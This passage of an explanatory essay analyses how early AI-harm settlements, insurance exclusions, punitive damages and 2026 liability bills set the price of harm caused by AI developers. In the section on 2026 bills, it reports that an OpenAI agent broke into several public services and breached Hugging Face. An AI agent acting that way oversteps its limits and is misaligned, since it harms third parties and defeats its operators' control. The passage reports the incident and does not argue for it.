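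If AI companies treat harm as a predictable cost, their financial statements should eventually show it. Under American accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a lawsuit once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. A known settlement price makes that estimate easier. If an AI developer had been telling investors that it could not estimate its losses from a type of claim, then gave a figure just after a rival settled, that would be good evidence that it was using the rival's price. To find out whether it also accepted more harm, researchers would have to check whether it delayed or dropped safeguards afterwards.

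Reserves are still an imperfect guide. Meta recorded its $10 billion expense because it had signed a deal, and a private company does not have to publish its accounts.

Insurance complicates the model because the insurer pays the claims. Suppose the company in the example pays an insurer a flat $22 million a year to cover its $20 million of settlements. The $8 million safeguard now saves the insurer $10 million and the company nothing, so the company buys it only if the insurer lowers the premium in return. An insurer can do that if it can check how careful each customer is and has enough past claims to estimate how much that care reduces payouts.

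Since late 2025 some American insurers have moved to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and Verisk, a company whose standard wording many insurers use, has issued optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that knew the usual price and frequency of these claims could charge for them, so the exclusions suggest that many insurers don't think they know. Insurers may also fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. An exclusion leaves the company that uses or sells the AI system to pay the whole claim, which gives it more reason to be careful if it can afford to pay.

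### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

A company that causes 100 similar injuries a year quickly learns how often they happen and what they cost, and it can adjust its spending as the price changes. This doesn't help much with a disaster that might happen once in a century or never.

If an accident had a 26% chance of happening each year, a company would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. Ten years without an accident therefore can't rule out a risk that high, let alone distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in 10,000. A settlement price doesn't help a company estimate that risk, because it reflects what a claim costs, not how often disasters occur.

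Firms can also accept more harm when the damage could exceed what they are worth. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $100 million a year, even if every victim sues and every court awards full damages. It would refuse to spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger completely.

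A known settlement price can't simply be multiplied to cover mass deaths. Anthropic could pay $3,000 a book for 482,460 books because the total was a small part of the company's value, but no company could pay the usual price for a death to millions of families. The safeguards that a low price encourages might not help either. A developer might respond to small claims by filtering what its chatbot tells teenagers, which would reduce those claims but wouldn't stop someone from using a different model to attack a power grid.

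## What could courts and lawmakers do about a badly set first price?

If an early settlement prices a harm too low or too high, judges and legislators can change what else negotiators know, what the early deal covers and what a court would award without a settlement, though they can't make negotiators forget the figure. Some of these changes would weaken the five ways one settlement can influence the next (coordination, information, anchoring, norms and contract), and others would strengthen them.

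### Is settling itself the mistake?

*Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) compares settling a civil case to plea bargaining in a criminal one. Fiss, a Yale law professor, argued that a poor claimant may accept too little because she needs the money now or can't pay for a trial. The people who sign for a group may have no real authority from its members. A judge who later has to enforce or change the deal has no trial findings to rely on. Fiss thought that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to resolve disputes, so the public can lose from a settlement that satisfies both sides. In a new field, that loss includes a ruling on whether the company was liable at all.

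In their 1994 article "Most Cases Settle", Marc Galanter and Mia Cahill thought settlements were neither good nor bad in themselves, and asked which ones are good and how courts could encourage those. Courts already influence many settlements. Galanter's *The emergence of the judge as a mediator in civil cases* describes judges who encourage, broker or actively mediate negotiations. Issacharoff and Klonoff's *The Public Value of Settlement* defends settlement in mass litigation, where lawyers who combine thousands of claims can match a wealthy defendant.

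The AI cases give both sides some support. Three authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic for a class of copyright owners, so they were not too weak to bargain. But Fiss's objection about authority applies to the Clearview deal, because nobody negotiated it on behalf of people outside four favoured states.

### Trying some cases first

A judge who holds several bellwether trials before any mass settlement gives both sides evidence of what claims are worth beyond the first payment. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million over one death linked to Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn the year before. A state cap would have cut the award to about $26 million, and an appeals court later threw it out. Merck kept going to trial and won most of the cases that followed. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 47,000 claims, or roughly $100,000 each. Merck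 would probably have paid far more if it had settled every claim within a month of the first verdict.

A few trials give only a rough estimate of the claimant's chance of winning. If that chance is 40%, claimants will win none of five test trials about 8% of the time, and four or five of them about 9% of the time. So roughly one set of five trials in six would give both sides a badly wrong idea of their chances. Twenty trials would almost never give such an extreme result, but they could take years, and injured people would have to wait for their money.

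Companies can also settle the test cases they expect to lose, as the drug distributors did in Ohio. A judge can't forbid this, but can have another case ready to replace each one that settles, so that a settlement only delays the first verdict. The California judge overseeing 33 suits against OpenAI could do this. A federal judge coordinating cases from other districts has less freedom, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that the judge must send them back for trial unless the parties agree otherwise.

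Several verdicts would weaken the coordination, information and norms routes, because no single figure would stand out and negotiators would have direct evidence of how juries decide. Anchoring could get worse at first, since one early verdict may be more extreme than any settlement. Most-favoured-nation clauses would work as before.

Trials can also give lawmakers evidence, a benefit that a payment can't replace. Emails and documents from the social media litigation have already played a part in legislative hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*.

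### Asking judges to check the price

A judge who reviews a class settlement can compare it with what a trial would probably bring or with what similar classes received. The first comparison is harder. In *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), the appeals judge Richard Posner criticised a trial judge for approving a deal without estimating the value of the claims, and used invented numbers to show how to do it. In his example, a class has a 0.5% chance of winning $5 billion, a 20% chance of winning $200 million and a 30% chance of winning $10 million, and otherwise gets nothing. Its claims are worth $25 million plus $40 million plus $3 million, or $68 million.

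Putting percentages on a case's possible outcomes makes lawyers state their assumptions, which objectors can then attack. Judge Donato refused to do this in the Facebook case, and he had a point, because the resulting value is unreliable if the probabilities are made up. Even so, the exercise shows a judge which assumptions to question. In Posner's example, raising the chance of the $5 billion award from 0.5% to 1% adds $25 million to the estimated value of the case.

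Judges can compare a settlement with earlier ones more easily than they can estimate what the case would be worth at trial. The federal court in Northern California, which handled the Facebook and Anthropic settlements, asks lawyers seeking approval to report at least one comparable settlement. These comparisons strengthen the influence of early settlements through anchoring and norms, especially because the lawyers seeking approval choose them. Estimating the value of a trial weakens both effects. Either kind of review takes time and can undo a deal that would have paid people, and neither covers a private settlement with one family, such as those Character.AI made.

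### Narrower releases and fewer secrets

A wrong price does less damage if it covers fewer claims. Suppose a company that injures 100 people a year settles two years of claims too cheaply. If the release also covers the next ten years, the low price applies to 1,200 injuries instead of 200. Judges can refuse to approve a release of future claims, and federal courts generally limit class releases to claims that arise from the same facts as the lawsuit. A company may still pay a large sum for a narrow release, as Anthropic did in its deal with authors, which released only claims over past copying of listed books. Anthropic would presumably have paid more for a wider release, so claimants give up some money to keep their later claims.

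If later negotiators read a narrow release, they can see that the earlier payment bought something different, so they are less likely to coordinate on its price. The release does little to reduce anchoring, because people remember "$3,000 a book" without the conditions.

Laws that limit secrecy in settlements mainly protect information about the harm. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 bars court orders that conceal a public hazard, meaning something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. It also voids any part of a settlement that conceals one. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a public hazard. A company can probably still hide how much it paid, since the law covers information about the danger. California's law on settlements of sexual harassment suits explicitly lets the parties keep the amount confidential but not the facts.

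Such laws help later claimants prove their cases without revealing the going rate. They also cost the first claimant money, because in Daughety and Reinganum's model a company pays extra for silence. She would lose more of that premium if the amount had to be public. If only one figure came out, disclosure would also strengthen coordination, anchoring and norms.

Publishing many amounts together would be better. Florida already requires insurers to report medical malpractice claims once they close, including what they paid. A similar register of chatbot settlements could list the injury, the claimant's age and the scope of the release without naming anyone. It would include the low payments that lawyers don't talk about, and Bavli and Mozer's experiment suggests that scattered figures have less influence than closely grouped ones. But there have been only a handful of settlements so far,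 so readers could easily work out which family received what.

### Damages that legislators set

Legislators can replace the first settlement with a figure of their own. Illinois did so for biometric scans, and the recent timeclock settlements came out close to its $1,000. A legislated sum makes coordination easier, and elected officials chose it and can amend it. Earlier settlements then have less influence as information and as norms, since claimants have less reason to study what others received.

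The officials can also choose badly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would require developers of certain advanced systems to complete a federal evaluation before deploying them. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security company. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, about a quarter of Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. The bill would also prohibit the deployment, but without that ban a large developer might consider the fine affordable.

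Another method is to multiply damages to make up for victims who never claim. If only one victim in ten claims, damages would be multiplied by ten. American antitrust law triples damages, and juries can award punitive damages in some other cases. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, on top of $5,000 each in compensation. Posner, who also wrote that opinion, reasoned partly that a company that often escapes paying should pay more when it is caught.

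The Supreme Court said the same year that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Multiplying the total award by ten means punitive damages of nine times the compensation, which just fits. If only one victim in twenty claimed, the ratio would have to be 19 to one for the company to pay for all the harm. Large awards also attract claimants. If a tenfold multiplier raised the share of victims who claim from 10% to 40%, the company would pay four times the harm it did.

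Multiplying damages makes parties less likely to coordinate on a low early price, because it raises the settlement range until claimants would no longer accept that price. The first multiplied award could itself become a powerful anchor for later settlements.

### Charging for disasters in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Weil (2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages in the smaller cases they can handle to charge AI developers for the risk of harms too large for anyone to compensate.

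The AI company worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. It couldn't pay $900 billion of that, so the unpaid expected harm is $900 million a year. If the same weakness in its models also caused three smaller accidents a year that reached court, adding $300 million to each award would make the company bear the whole expected cost. It would then buy the $300 million safeguard it refused before.

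The sum depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the court put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, it would add only $30 million to each award. In a discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that a company might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the larger danger alone. In the example, a $50 million filter that stopped only the three small accidents would save the company $900 million a year. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the small and large risks move together. Damages would then rise little for an accident that a simple filter could prevent, and a lot for one that only a safer model could prevent.

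The amount would depend on future risk, so past payments would be a poor guide to it, which weakens the information and norms routes. Weil says in his summary that current law is an obstacle because it requires provable negligence and limits punitive damages. By February 2026 he was also calling for strict liability and for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would help in cases like Purdue and Clearview, where the defendant's wealth capped the price.

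Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give lawsuits a smaller role, seeing tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a response to them.

### Copying the safety terms

Later negotiators can copy an early deal's rules as well as its price, as TikTok and Alabama did with parts of Meta's settlement. In May 2026 three organisations published a guide to choosing such rules for social media and chatbot companies. The guide, Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, including those in tobacco and opioid cases, and finds that lasting reform typically combines court-ordered changes with money. Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations, represents families suing OpenAI, so it has a direct interest in courts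 adopting the guide. Its announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) sorts remedies into prevention, mitigation and governance and recommends combining them.

A good template would deliberately help safety terms spread through coordination and norms, and negotiators might then care less about matching earlier payments. A weak template could spread just as easily. If the first chatbot settlement adopted a poor age check, later companies could present it as the industry standard. Fiss's objection also applies, because a judge who has heard no evidence would struggle to decide years later whether a design rule still works. An outside auditor, like Meta's, is one way to supply that evidence.

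### The liability bills of 2026

Most current bills would affect the price by changing a claimant's chance of winning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into several public services, after news of its breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts already have a rule for such cases. That rule makes people liable for harm from unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, without proof of carelessness.

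The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Suppose a hacked company has lost $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If the Act raised the company's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, the settlement range would rise from $300,000–$500,000 to $700,000–$900,000. A $450,000 settlement from before the Act would then be too low to be a plausible outcome, which weakens every route except contract by which it could affect later settlements. The draft would also set civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also concerns harm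 that AI agents do to third parties (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Neither draft is aimed at users such as the teenagers in the chatbot suits. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would help them more by classifying AI systems as products, a classification OpenAI disputes in San Francisco. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would apply to suits that begin after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. The 33 suits already under way would therefore not automatically benefit.

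A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, combines strict liability for catastrophic harm with class actions and a ban on forced arbitration. The ban would affect the settlement price, since an arbitration clause was one reason TikTok's users settled for so little.

An Illinois bill would instead protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. The bill would often set the price of the largest harms at zero, since a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for an accident that killed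 99 people and nothing for one that killed 100. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such offers, that a company with immunity can be open about its practices with less legal risk.

Legislators may weaken any of these bills before they pass. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that California's 2025 AI safety law lost liability provisions after industry lobbying. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps. Jahangir (2026) discusses them in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules.

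Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Character.AI settled less than 15 months after Megan Garcia sued, so companies could settle the first claims over rogue AI agents before the new rules took effect.
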